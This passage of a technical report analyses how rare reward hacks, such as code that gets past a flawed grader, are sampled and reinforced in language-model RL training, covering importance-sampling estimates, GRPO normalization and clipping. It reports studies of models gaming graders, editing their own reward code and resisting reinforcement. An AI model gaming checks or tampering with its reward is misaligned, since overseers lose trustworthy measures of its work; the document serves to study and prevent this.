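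A forecast that uses a single value of p is overconfident, because p is uncertain. If the 1 in 10,000 comes from one sighting in 10,000 samples, the expected number of occurrences in the running example could be anywhere from 0.13 to 29. Averaging over the possible rates requires a prior, which is an assumption about which rates were plausible before the count. A common choice is the Jeffreys prior, which in effect adds half a sighting to the count. With this prior, the chance that the run never samples the exploit rises from 0.6% to about 7%. If the developer had not seen the exploit in 10,000 samples, the same prior would give a 60% chance that the run samples it at least once.

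Uneven rates across prompts also affect the chance that a run samples the behavior at all. In the earlier example, where one prompt in 1,000 accounts for every occurrence, the expected number in the run is still about 5. But if each step draws its prompts at random, the run has roughly a 7% chance of never sampling the exploit, because it may never draw that prompt.

All these estimates assume that the model samples in its usual way. But *Exploration Hacking* reports that models trained to consistently avoid a rewarded behavior can resist reinforcement of it.

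### Estimating rates too low to count

Direct counting becomes expensive for very rare behaviors. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, put the cost of reliably estimating a probability near 1 in 100,000 at about a million samples. The main alternative is importance sampling. The developer draws samples from a different model, called the proposal, that shows the behavior often, and corrects for the difference by weighting each sighting:

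estimated rate = (1/n) Σ h(x_i) · p(x_i)/q(x_i)

Here h is 1 if response x_i shows the behavior and 0 otherwise, p(x_i) is the original model's probability of writing that response, and q(x_i) is the proposal's. If the proposal writes a certain exploit a thousand times as often as the original model does, each occurrence in the sample gets a weight of 1/1000.

Importance sampling can work well. To get a proposal distribution, Angell and colleagues added a vector to a model's internal activations to make it less likely to refuse harmful requests, then blended the altered model's token probabilities with the original's to keep the two models close. The results matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate rates near 1 in 10,000. But the brute-force estimates used 10,000 samples per request, so Angell and colleagues could not use them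 to check much lower rates.

In 2026 EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, tried using importance sampling to estimate the rate of reward hacks. If the estimate were many orders of magnitude below one per training run, a developer could conclude that the run was very unlikely to produce a reward hacker. The experiment used GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight reasoning model, and about 1,200 programming problems. Each problem had a grader with one of 26 kinds of flaw, and a hint in the problem revealed the flaw.

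The researchers assumed that a reasoning model would usually think about an exploit before carrying it out. They first fine-tuned a copy of the model, called the donor, on problems paired with exploits, with no reasoning in between. Then they had the donor reason about the problems. Because the fine-tuning included no reasoning, they hoped that the donor's reasoning would still look natural to the original model while leading toward exploits. Finally, they gave the original model the first few words of the donor's reasoning, let it finish, and weighted each successful exploit by how much less likely the original model was than the donor to write those words.

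The donor's openings were more natural than the alternatives. At five words, their average log-probability under the original model was −15.8, compared with −28.8 for openings written by Claude Sonnet 4.6, a factor of about 440,000 in probability. They also led to exploits in 4.1% of attempts, compared with 0.5% for the Claude openings.

EleutherAI needed a model whose exploit rate rose predictably, so it used supervised fine-tuning on examples of exploits instead of reinforcement learning. It saved checkpoints during training and compared the importance-sampling estimates with direct counts.

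| Checkpoint (training step) | Importance-sampling estimate | Direct count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000000003 | 0.00029 |
| 6 | 0.00005 | 0.0030 |
| 15 | 0.00000005 | 0.0045 |
| 44 | 0.012 | 0.066 |
| 100 | 1.1 | 0.44 |

Up to checkpoint 15, the estimates were two to five orders of magnitude too low. The direct count at checkpoint 1 was uncertain because it was based on only two exploits in about 10,000 attempts, but even the low end of its 95% interval is thousands of times higher than the estimate. Later estimates were closer, but the weights were so noisy that some estimates exceeded 1, which is impossible for a probability.

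Errors this large would mislead anyone who put the estimates into the waiting-time formulas. The running example would almost certainly never sample an exploit at the rate estimated for checkpoint 1, but it would sample about 15 at the rate from the direct count.

Importance sampling is correct on average, but here that average depended on very rare samples with enormous weights, which a small sample almost always misses. The early estimates relied on between one and ten successful exploits. They missed the most common route to an exploit because the method's assumption was wrong. EleutherAI searched the reasoning in genuine exploits for words such as "exploit", "cheat" and "bypass". The reasoning contained no such word in three of four exploits at checkpoint 6, 62.5% of 56 at checkpoint 15, and 16.7% of 192 at checkpoint 44. A word search can miss a plan phrased in other terms, but the pattern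 suggests that most early exploits were accidents, in which the model reasoned normally and happened to write code that got past the grader.

The estimates looked better for four kinds of exploit that didn't appear in the direct counts until checkpoint 25, when their estimated rate was 0.00081 and their counted rate was 0.00099. These exploits tended to be more complicated, so deliberate reasoning may matter more for them. But the estimates and counts converged around checkpoint 25 for all the exploits, and these four had no earlier sightings to compare with the estimates.

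The trend in the estimates was more useful than their size. EleutherAI tried to predict which kinds of exploit would eventually exceed a rate of 10% from how fast the estimates rose over the first few checkpoints. With checkpoints up to about step 14, ranking the kinds by how fast their estimates rose put every kind that later emerged above every kind that didn't. EleutherAI cautions that the test was easy. It had only 16 cases, and most of the negative ones came from models that had never trained on exploits. It is also unknown whether the trend would be as informative in reinforcement learning, where hacking and honest behavior come from the same training data.

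Computing the probability of a known exploit directly takes less compute than any sampling, but it works only when the exploit has a nearly fixed wording. Lyu and colleagues found that the total log-probability of each pattern's standard strings predicted which patterns would become common about as well as counting did. In EleutherAI's test, the log-probability of example exploits did no better than chance. A program can redefine a test function in many ways, so the probability of one version is a poor guide to the total.

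Weighted ensemble sampling, the method of Liu and colleagues, draws every token from the original model instead of a separate proposal distribution. At intervals, it pauses to copy the partial responses that seem to be heading toward the rare behavior and drop some of the others, then adjusts the weights so that the total probability stays the same. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average however the partial responses are grouped. The method saves samples only if promising responses can be identified early from the model's internal activations. That seems less likely for exploits that arise by accident, and the experiments covered safety-related behaviors such as toxic stories, not reward hacking.

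Other methods estimate rare behavior across prompts instead of within responses. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured the probability of a harmful output for each prompt in a small set, fitted a line to the ten highest values on a transformed scale, and extrapolated to much larger sets. When they used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000, the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of the misuse tests. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) traces another approach, importance sampling over inputs, to work by Wu and Hilton. Both approaches mainly address deployment, where the prompts are unknown. In training, the developer has the full list of prompts, but can use Jones and colleagues' method to estimate from a sample how likely the worst prompts are to produce the behavior.

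### How low a rate still matters

Denison and colleagues at Anthropic made an early measurement of a low rate in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024). They trained a model on a series of environments that it could exploit in increasingly serious ways, from flattery to altering a checklist. They then placed it, without further training, in an environment where it could edit the code that computed its reward, and it did so in less than 1% of attempts.

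Readers of the paper disagreed online about how worrying such a low rate is. One argued that concern should depend on whether a reward hack is frequent enough to appear in a production run, because training reinforces the hack once it occurs. On this view, concern should rise steeply around some threshold, perhaps 1 in a million, and the difference between 1 and 2 in 10,000 hardly matters because both are far above it. The same reader argued that if Denison and colleagues had gone on to train the model in the final environment, the resulting rate would have alarmed everyone.

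Another reader objected to naming a threshold. The argument applies when training reinforces the behavior, but if the worry is a single catastrophic act in deployment, the frequency itself matters. Even for reinforced behavior, nobody knows how many attempts a future run will include, how strong the incentive will be, or how good the model will be at finding the hack, so a higher measured rate should always cause somewhat more concern. The two largely agreed in the end that the threshold exists, that its location is uncertain, and that factors of two matter little.

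The counting formula gives the approximate base rate a behavior needs to appear in a run of known size. The chance of sampling the behavior at least once is 1 − exp(−pNT), which rises from 5% to 95% as p increases about 58-fold. In the running example, this happens between 1 in a million and 1 in 17,000. For 1,000 steps of 8,192 rollouts, it happens between about 1 in 160 million and 1 in 2.7 million. An exploit with a base rate of 1 in a million would therefore probably never appear in the first run and would almost certainly appear in the second.

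The formula covers only the chance of sampling the behavior, but the first reader's argument also depends on each occurrence being reinforced strongly enough. The unseeded run by Lyu and colleagues sampled its patterns five times, and none of them took over. If a run will sample a behavior only a few times, doubling the base rate can matter because it doubles the number of chances for growth to start and leaves more of the run for that growth to continue.

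## How hard one sampled occurrence pushes the model: reward size, group size and normalization

Whether a few occurrences are enough to start an exploit growing depends on g, the rise in log-odds that each one causes. Since g is proportional to the advantage of the rollout containing the exploit, we can compare training setups by that advantage, which depends on the size of the exploit's reward, the number of rollouts in the group, and whether the software divides advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards.

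The simplest case is a prompt too hard for the model to solve honestly. All K rollouts in the group fail except one, which passes by using the exploit. A rare exploit nearly always appears alone like this. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000 and a group size of 16, the chance that any of the other 15 rollouts also shows it is about 0.15%. (Honest successes in the same group shrink the exploit's advantage, and we come to them later.)

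### Reward size without normalization

Suppose every failure earns the same reward and the exploit earns R more. The group's average is then R/K above the failures' reward, and subtracting it gives these advantages:

- the exploit: R(1 − 1/K)
- each failure: −R/K

Adding the same amount to every reward changes nothing, so only the gap R matters. In a group of 16, an exploit that turns a reward of 0 into 1 has an advantage of 0.94. A formatting trick that earns a bonus of 0.01 has an advantage of 0.0094, so it is pushed a hundredth as hard. If the grader gives +1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0, as in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, the gap doubles and the exploit's advantage rises to 1.88. Group size hardly matters, since going from 16 to 64 rollouts raises the exploit's advantage only from 0.94 to 0.98.

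### Dividing by the standard deviation

The original GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In our group, one reward is R(1 − 1/K) above the average and K − 1 rewards are R/K below it, so the standard deviation is

σ = √( [R²(1 − 1/K)² + (K − 1)·R²/K²] / K ) = R·√(K − 1)/K

Dividing the exploit's advantage by this gives

R(1 − 1/K) / (R·√(K − 1)/K) = √(K − 1)

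If the exploit is the only success in a group of K samples, subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives it an advantage of √(K − 1), which is 3.87 for a group of 16 and 7.94 for a group of 64. Each failure gets −1/√(K − 1), or −0.26 for a group of 16. Some software computes the standard deviation with K − 1 in the denominator instead of K. The exploit's advantage is then (K − 1)/√K, or 3.75 for a group of 16, and the difference is small enough to ignore.

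The reward gap R cancels under group-level normalization. If fifteen rollouts earn exactly 0 and one earns 0.01 for including a certain heading, the update pushes the heading as hard as it would push a correct solution that earned 1. The same happens if fifteen rollouts earn 1 and one earns 1.01. A developer who uses this normalization therefore can't dismiss an exploit just because it adds little reward.

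The effect is strongest in groups of two, where the better rollout gets +1 and the worse one −1, however close their rewards were. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that normalization therefore keeps only the sign of the difference. In the paper's experiments with a bonus for answers that differ from the rest of the group, dividing by the standard deviation also shifted the point where training settled by up to 0.19, and a trained 9-billion-parameter model came within 0.01 of the predicted values.

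Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, trained language models to suggest lists of films, books and music in reply to requests on Reddit. In one version, the reward for a title was the share of people answering the request who named it. If one list in a group contained a title that 1 of 40 people had named, and the other lists contained no named title at that position, normalization gave that title the same advantage as if all 40 had named it.

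This version diverged when Li and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model without controlling list length. After about 850 steps, the model's KL divergence from its starting point, a measure of how much its output distribution has changed, rose from 0.6 to 47. But a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model with length control trained normally on the same reward and did as well as with an all-or-nothing reward. They therefore treat the amplification as a worst case.

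### When a small bonus stops counting

The cancellation is exact only if the software divides by the standard deviation alone. In practice, it adds a small constant to avoid dividing by zero when all the rewards are equal. Li and colleagues add 10⁻⁴ to the standard deviation. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) analyzes a version that adds the constant to the variance before taking the square root. The table shows the exploit's advantage in a group of 16 when the other 15 rewards are identical.

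| Extra reward for the exploit | No division | Division, no constant | 10⁻⁴ added to the standard deviation | 10⁻⁵ added to the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 3.87 | 3.87 | 3.87 |
| 0.01 | 0.0094 | 3.87 | 3.72 | 2.35 |
| 0.001 | 0.00094 | 3.87 | 2.74 | 0.30 |
| 0.0001 | 0.000094 | 3.87 | 0.75 | 0.03 |

Adding 10⁻⁵ to the variance suppresses small bonuses more than adding 10⁻⁴ to the standard deviation, because the square root of 10⁻⁵ is about 0.003. With either constant, a bonus of 0.01 still gets more than half of the full push.

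Variation in reward from other sources matters more. Suppose the reward also includes a length penalty or a score from a language-model judge, and this part varies across the group with a standard deviation of s. The exploit's average advantage is then approximately

R(1 − 1/K) / √( s² + R²(K − 1)/K² )

If s is 0.1, an exploit that adds 1 to the reward still has an advantage of about 3.6 in a group of 16, but one that adds a bonus of only 0.01 has an average advantage of 0.09. In the second case, the noise in the exploit's own score is much larger than the bonus on any single occurrence, so the update is almost as likely to discourage the exploit as to reinforce it. The bonus can matter only if the run samples the exploit often enough for the noise to average out, which is unlikely if the exploit is rare.

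The cancellation therefore matters most when the grader gives only a few distinct rewards and most groups are tied, which is common when the grader is a program that checks answers or runs tests.

### Successes rarer than one per group

Some analyses suggest that normalization favors rare successes far more than √(K − 1). Mroueh analyzed GRPO with rewards of 0 and 1 and calculated the mean and standard deviation from the model's true success probability p on the prompt. The advantages are then

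- success: √((1 − p)/p)
- failure: −√(p/(1 − p))

On a prompt where only the exploit succeeds, p is the exploit's rate on that prompt. If p is 1 in 10,000, a success has an advantage of 100. Mroueh correctly says that training with these weights reinforces successes strongly when successes are rare and penalizes failures strongly when failures are rare. But the formula for successes holds only for groups large enough to contain many successes.

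Even if the model succeeds only once in 10,000 samples on average, the lowest nonzero success rate in a group of 16 is 1 in 16. Putting p = 1/16 into Mroueh's formula gives an advantage of √15, or about 3.87, the same as before. Most groups have no successes, so all their advantages are zero.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, worked out the update for groups of any size. If k of the K rollouts succeed, the update for that prompt is

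(√(k(K − k))/K) · (average gradient of the successes − average gradient of the failures)

where a rollout's gradient is the gradient of its log-probability. The first factor is the standard deviation of the rewards. Without the division, the factor is the square of that, k(K − k)/K². Both are zero when every rollout fails or every rollout succeeds.

To get the expected growth, Bay and Yearick consider a model in which a single adjustable number, the log-odds of success, controls each prompt. The difference between the two average gradients is then exactly 1. Averaging the update over the possible values of k gives

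(1/K) · Σ C(K, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(K−k) · √(k(K − k)), summed over k from 1 to K − 1

The next step is our own derivation from this sum, not a result that Bay and Yearick report. When p is far below 1/K, groups with two or more successes are so rare that only the k = 1 term matters. A group contains one success with probability of about Kp, and the update is then √(K − 1)/K, so the expected update is

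Kp · √(K − 1)/K = p·√(K − 1)

The exact policy gradient for the same model is p(1 − p), or almost exactly p. Normalization therefore multiplies the expected growth of a rare behavior by about √(K − 1), which is 3.87 for a group of 16, not by 100. (GRPO without the division falls short of the exact gradient by the factor of 15/16 that we met earlier, so the division multiplies its update by 4.13.)

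The table compares the formulas for a group of 16.

| Success rate p | Groups with no signal | Expected update, no division | Expected update, with division | Large-group formula, with division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 18.5% | 0.084 | 0.256 | 0.300 |
| 1 in 100 | 85.1% | 0.0093 | 0.037 | 0.099 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 98.4% | 0.00094 | 0.0039 | 0.032 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.8% | 0.000094 | 0.00039 | 0.010 |

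The large-group formula is only 17% too high at a rate of 1 in 10, so it works well for ordinary hard problems, but it is 26 times too high at 1 in 10,000. A forecast based on it would make the running example look far more dangerous than it is.

Bay and Yearick also give a rule for how large a group must be for the large-group formula to hold. At a success rate of 1 in 10,000, the rule gives 25,000 rollouts of a single prompt for accuracy within 5%, but they warn that it underestimates the group size needed at very low rates.

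They tested their formulas in a simulated run with 6,000 prompts, each controlled by one number, and groups of 8. The starting success rates came from Big-Math, a dataset that records how often an 8-billion-parameter Llama model solved each problem in 64 attempts. According to the large-group formula, the division should raise the share of the total update that goes to very easy and very hard prompts from 13.9% to 24.7%. In the simulation it rose only from 14.3% to 17.0%, because in so many of these groups all 8 attempts got the same result. The simulated prompts share no weights, so the test doesn't measure transfer between prompts.

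### Methods that treat unanimous groups differently

Bay and Yearick calculate that 44% of the Big-Math prompts would give no signal with groups of 8. Several GRPO variants try to reduce this waste, and some affect rare exploits.

DAPO, a widely used variant, discards unanimous groups and samples others to replace them. In the simulated run, it drew 3.5 times as many rollouts as it trained on. An estimate of how often a run will sample an exploit should include all of these rollouts, because the exploit can also appear in the discarded ones.

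Another approach gives samples a nonzero advantage even when the whole group received the same reward. In *Save Your Saturated Data*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models only on problems that the models had already solved in all eight attempts. One of their methods, zero-padding, adds a few imaginary rewards of 0 before computing the mean and standard deviation. With two zeros, each of the eight successes gets an advantage of +0.5. Zero-padding raised the average benchmark score of a 1.7-billion-parameter model from 28.9 to 29.2 with two zeros and 30.7 with three, but lowered that of a 4-billion-parameter model from 38.7 to 32.9 with two and 35.9 with three.

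Zero-padding also removes a safeguard. If all eight rollouts pass and one of them used an exploit, standard GRPO does not reinforce the exploit, because every advantage is zero. With zero-padding, the exploit gets the same positive advantage as the seven honest solutions.

### Group size and rollout length

The software usually averages the update over all N rollouts in the step. In the one-number model, a single success in a group of K rollouts therefore raises the exploit's log-odds by an amount proportional to √(K − 1)/N if advantages are divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and (1 − 1/K)/N if they aren't.

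With N fixed at 256, larger groups increase the push from a lone success. With 16 prompts and groups of 16, a lone success has a weight of 3.87/256, or 0.015. With four prompts and groups of 64, the weight is 7.94/256, or 0.031, so each occurrence of the same exploit gets about twice the push. The expected number of occurrences per step doesn't change.

Alternatively, a developer can keep 16 prompts and raise the group size from 16 to 64, which raises N to 1,024. The exploit then appears four times as often, but each occurrence gets about half the push because the average covers more rollouts. Expected growth doubles in both cases. Without the division, group size has almost no effect on expected growth, though more rollouts per step make the growth steadier.

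Rollout length can also matter. The standard GRPO loss averages over the tokens of each rollout, as *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) describes. If an exploit depends on a single token, the push on that token is therefore inversely proportional to the rollout's length. With the same advantage, the deciding token gets ten times as much push in a 200-token program as in a 2,000-token one. This favors exploits that cut the work short, such as exiting before any test runs. Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right") removes the division by both length and standard deviation.

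### Group-level, batch-level or no division

Some software subtracts the group's average but divides by the standard deviation of all N rewards in the batch, so a lone exploit's advantage also depends on the rewards for other prompts. The table shows this advantage in a step with 16 groups of 16, ignoring stabilizing constants.

| Method | Exploit worth 1 | Bonus worth 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| No division | 0.94 | 0.0094 |
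| Group standard deviation | 3.87 | 3.87 |
| Batch standard deviation, when half of all rollouts earn 1 | 1.9 | 0.019 |
| Batch standard deviation, when every other rollout in the batch earns 0 | 15 | 15 |
| Group mean | 15 | 15 |

In a typical batch, where many rollouts succeed and many fail, batch-level normalization pushes the exploit about half as hard as group-level normalization does. It also keeps the push proportional to the reward, so the 0.01 bonus gets 1/200 of the push it gets under group-level normalization.

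Early in training on a very hard environment, batch-level normalization can be more dangerous than group-level normalization. If almost nothing succeeds, the standard deviation of the batch's rewards is tiny, so the first success gets a very large advantage. The two methods give the same advantage when the batch's overall success rate is 1/K, and batch-level normalization gives a larger one below that rate. If an exploit is the only behavior that has ever earned reward in an environment, batch-level normalization therefore pushes it about four times as hard as group-level normalization at these sizes.

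The last row is a variant that divides by the group's mean reward. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* includes it as MaxRL. If failures earn exactly 0, a lone success has an advantage of K − 1, or 63 in a group of 64.

These methods differ much less in their effect on accuracy. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* compares them on grade-school mathematics with a 1-billion-parameter model, changing one choice at a time. After 80 steps, the variant with neither the length division nor the standard-deviation division scored 0.3 and 1.8 percentage points above the standard method in two runs, which is about the same as the difference between the runs themselves. Li and colleagues found that dividing by the group's standard deviation instead of the batch's improved their 2-billion-parameter recommender by 0.5 to 0.7 points but made no clear difference to their method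 at larger sizes. A developer could therefore switch methods for accuracy or convenience, see no change in benchmark scores, and still change the push on a rare exploit several-fold.

### Lucky guesses weighted like reasoned answers

Within a group, normalization gives the same advantage to every rollout with the same reward. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (Wang, Basu and colleagues, 2026) studies what this means for answers that are right by luck. On a multiple-choice question with four options, blind guessing gets an average of 4 out of 16 right. If only one rollout in a group of 16 is right, the group has done worse than chance, but the correct rollout gets an advantage of 3.87. If eight are right, each correct rollout gets an advantage of 1.

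The division causes only part of that gap. Without it, the two advantages would be 0.94 and 0.50, a ratio of 1.9. The division raises the ratio to 3.9.

They call the part of the advantage that comes from guessing the spurious advantage, and they argue that it is common outside multiple-choice tests as well. In the MATH training set, a collection of competition problems, 56% of the answers have a form that makes guessing feasible, such as a small integer. A model that always answered "2" would get 2.69% of the problems right. The ten most common answers cover 20.6% of the problems. (The paper gives 20.6% as the accuracy of choosing uniformly among those ten, but that strategy would be right only about 2% of the time.)

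Their alternative, SignBalance, gives every correct rollout an advantage of +1, regardless of the other rollouts' rewards. The wrong rollouts split an equal total penalty, so if n of the K rollouts are correct, each wrong one gets −n/(K − n). They trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on MATH with groups of 16 for up to 1,000 steps, then tested it on eight mathematics benchmarks, four of which have a small set of possible answers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the methods they compared. RLOO subtracts the average reward of the other rollouts in the group from each rollout's reward and doesn't divide the result.

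| Method | SAT-Math (few possible answers) | AQuA (few possible answers) | MATH-500 (open answers) | Average of all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 65.6 | 29.5 | 56.6 | 34.2 |
| Dr. GRPO | 68.8 | 26.0 | 55.6 | 34.2 |
| RLOO | 67.2 | 30.7 | 55.8 | 34.8 |
| DAPO | 71.9 | 36.2 | 55.4 | 36.3 |
| SignBalance | 71.9 | 35.4 | 53.6 | 36.6 |

SignBalance had the best average. Its largest gains over GRPO were on SAT-Math and AQuA, as the explanation predicts, but it was 3 points worse on MATH-500. In a second test with a 3-billion-parameter model and a partly different set of benchmarks, its average lead over GRPO was smaller, 43.8 against 42.8. It also had the best average in a test on models that search for answers over several turns, at 37.8 against 36.4 for the next best method.

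These results are weak evidence that overweighting lucky guesses was the problem. When exactly one rollout in a group is correct, SignBalance and RLOO give identical advantages, +1 for the success and −1/15 for each failure. RLOO therefore also removes the extra weight on lone successes, but it gained only 0.5 points over GRPO. The rest of SignBalance's gain must come from groups with several successes, where it reinforces correct answers more strongly than RLOO does, or from chance. DAPO, which still divides by the standard deviation, did almost as well as SignBalance.

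Chance could account for much of the 6-point gain on SAT-Math. Every SAT-Math score in the comparison is a multiple of 1/64, so the benchmark probably has 64 questions, and the gain would be four more correct answers. The researchers also picked each run's best checkpoint by its average score on the same eight benchmarks. They did not count how many of the reinforced answers were guesses.

The study's arithmetic still applies to exploits. A checker that gives a guess the same reward as a derivation usually gives an exploit the same reward as a solution, so on a hard prompt both get the same normalized advantage of 3.87. Not dividing by the group's standard deviation would reduce the push on the exploit about fourfold, but it would also reduce the push on the first real solution to a hard problem by the same factor.

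### Why developers keep the division

The main argument for normalization is that it helps the model learn hard problems. In Bay and Yearick's simulation, the quarter of prompts that were hardest at the start reached an average success rate of 99% after 150 steps with normalization and 88% without it.

*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, Liang and colleagues, 2026) explains the benefit of normalization in terms of step size. In a simplified model where each prompt has one correct answer, the paper proves that the curvature of a prompt's expected reward is at most proportional to its reward variance, p(1 − p), where p is the probability of sampling the correct answer. Low curvature means the gradient changes slowly, so a larger step is safe. Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards gives larger steps to prompts with low variance, which are the very easy and the very hard ones.

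Their theory uses the true variance, but real runs estimate it from a few rollouts. At a success rate of 1 in 10,000, the true standard deviation is 0.01, while a group of 16 with one success gives an estimate of 0.24. The theory would therefore allow a much larger step than the run takes.

In experiments with a 1.5-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics, the methods were indistinguishable for the first 100 steps, when many groups of 8 samples had all succeeded or all failed and the rest had similar success rates. By step 300, group-level normalization was ahead of no division by about 3 percentage points on easier problems and 7 on harder ones. With a 7-billion-parameter model that had already solved most of its training problems, the methods ended with equal performance. Group-level normalization led when the same model trained on harder problems, though only in a single run.

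So a lone exploit gets the largest push on the same prompts where the division helps most. Developers are unlikely to give up that benefit to guard against an exploit they haven't seen.

The division also amplifies meaningless differences in reward. Li and colleagues point out that if the rewards in a group differ only by noise, the normalized advantages are still around 1 in size, and which rollouts get positive ones is random. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) observed a related problem while training models on multi-turn tasks such as planning and web navigation. They sorted prompts into six equal-sized bins by reward variance. The size of the update from the task reward rose with the variance, but prompts with almost no variance still produced substantial updates that carried almost no useful signal. Loss terms that don't depend on reward, such as the penalty for drifting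 from a reference model, stayed the same size on every prompt, so they dominated the update where rewards barely varied.

Their remedy is to rank the prompts in each step by reward variance and drop the lowest ones before the update. This could also stop a rare exploit, although they did not design it for that purpose. A group of 16 with one success has a reward variance of 0.06, the lowest possible for a group with mixed rewards, compared with 0.25 for an even split. If a step contains enough groups with more even splits, the filter discards the group with the lone exploit, and the exploit has no effect on the update. In an environment where nearly every rollout fails, the exploit's group would be the only one with any variance, and the filter would keep it.

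## What caps the update: clipping, the optimizer, the learning rate and the KL penalty

The advantage sets how much weight a rollout gets in the update, but later steps in the training software also change how far the model moves. The software may cut off a token's gradient, shrink the whole gradient, rescale it separately for each parameter, and add a pull back toward the starting model. Each of these steps affects a rare exploit differently from a common behavior.

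### The clip on probability ratios

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman et al., 2017), the PPO paper, introduced clipping, the best-known limit on the update. Clipping was meant to allow several updates on the same samples, which often changed the model so much that its performance collapsed. On seven simulated robotics tasks, where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1, repeated updates averaged −0.39 without a limit and 0.82 with clipping. GRPO also uses clipping.

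The limit applies to a ratio, r, for each token in a rollout: the token's probability under the current weights divided by its probability under the weights that generated the rollout. The software maximizes

min( r·A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A )

where A is the advantage and clip replaces any r outside the range with the nearest end of the range. The usual ε is 0.2. For a token with a positive advantage, the expression rises with r up to 1.2 and is flat after that, so the token's gradient drops to zero. For a token with a negative advantage, the gradient drops to zero once r falls below 0.8.

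Because the limit is a ratio, it gives rare tokens very little room to rise. A token with probability 0.01 reaches the limit at 0.012, while one at 0.9 can rise freely because it would reach the limit only at an impossible 1.08. In the *DAPO* runs (Yu, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), the tokens that hit the upper limit had an average probability below 0.2. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example in which a token rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. Its ratio of 100 is far beyond the limit although only 1% of the probability has moved, whereas a fall from 0.99 to 0.80 moves 19% and stays within the limit, with a ratio of 0.81.

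For a rare token, a 20% rise adds 0.18 to the log-odds, and the exploit in the running example needs a rise of 9.2 to reach a probability of one half. The 20% limit resets at each step because new rollouts come from the updated model. If a single token decides whether the exploit occurs, and its probability rises by exactly 20% at every step, it goes from 1 in 10,000 to one half in 47 steps. But in the running example the exploit is expected to be sampled only about five times, and five 20% rises would make it only 2.5 times as common.

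The software clips each token separately, so an exploit that depends on several token choices can become more likely in one step than an exploit that depends on a single choice. If it needs four tokens at 10% each, all four can rise to 12% in the same step, which roughly doubles the exploit's probability.

The clip also limits updates less strictly than these figures suggest. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) points out that it limits the objective's incentive to change the ratio, not the ratio itself. One large update can raise a token's ratio from 1 to 1.5. The clip then stops that token's gradient in later updates on the same rollouts, but it doesn't undo the rise.

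### Why the first update escapes the clip

At the first update of each step, the current weights are the ones that generated the rollouts, so every ratio is exactly 1 and clipping has no effect. If the software makes only one update per step, clipping has no effect at any point in the run, even when it is switched on.

Many runs split each step's rollouts into minibatches and make one update per minibatch. Yu and colleagues sampled 8,192 rollouts per step and made 16 updates of 512 rollouts each, so each rollout contributed to one update. In such a run, clipping can block an exploit's gradient only if earlier minibatches have already raised the probabilities of its tokens by more than the clip limit. Clipping limits the effect of the exploit's own gradient mainly when the run trains on the same rollouts more than once.

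Minibatches also increase the weight of each occurrence. A lone exploit with a normalized advantage of 3.87 has a weight of 0.015 if the software averages over the full batch of 256 rollouts, and 0.060 if it averages over a minibatch of 64.

Removing the clip can destabilize a run. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model to reach target numbers by arithmetic. With two updates per step, GRPO was stable with the clip and unstable without it. With one update per step, where the clip has no effect, GRPO improved at first and then collapsed. Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards, had a reward of 0.73 after 300 steps without the clip and 0.74 with it. Zhang and colleagues attribute its stability to smaller updates. With one update per step, the clip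 doesn't limit how strongly a rare exploit is reinforced, but the run may fail before the exploit becomes common.

### Raising the upper limit

Yu and colleagues raised the upper clip limit from 0.2 to 0.28 and kept the lower one at 0.2, because their model's rollouts were becoming nearly identical and they wanted unlikely tokens to have more room to grow. With the higher limit, a token at probability 0.01 can rise to 0.0128 before its gradient stops. The change raised entropy, and accuracy on a mathematics competition went from 36% to 38%. For a deciding token at 1 in 10,000, it cuts the minimum number of steps to reach a probability of one half from 47 to 35. A run by the UK AI Security Institute, covered later with the other exploit runs, also needed a raised limit.

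Other developers have adopted the same values. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) uses 0.2 and 0.28 and also drops any token whose ratio is below 0.5 or above 2. *BandPO* (2026) makes the allowed range depend on the token's probability.

The ratio can also work against rare tokens when it is within the clipping limits. The gradient of r·A is r·A·∇ log π, so the ratio multiplies each token's update. If earlier minibatches have halved the probability of an exploit's token, its reinforcement is halved too. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Importance Sampling Misallocates Credit* that this gives too little reinforcement to the tokens in successful rollouts that most need it, and that a higher limit only partly helps. The effect is probably small in most steps, since the average ratio over a response in their GRPO run was about 1.0004 and fixing all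 ratios at 1 left final accuracy about the same.

### Gradient-norm clipping

Gradient-norm clipping is a separate limit, despite the similar name. If the length (norm) of the gradient across all weights exceeds a threshold, often 1, the software scales the gradient down to that threshold without changing its direction.

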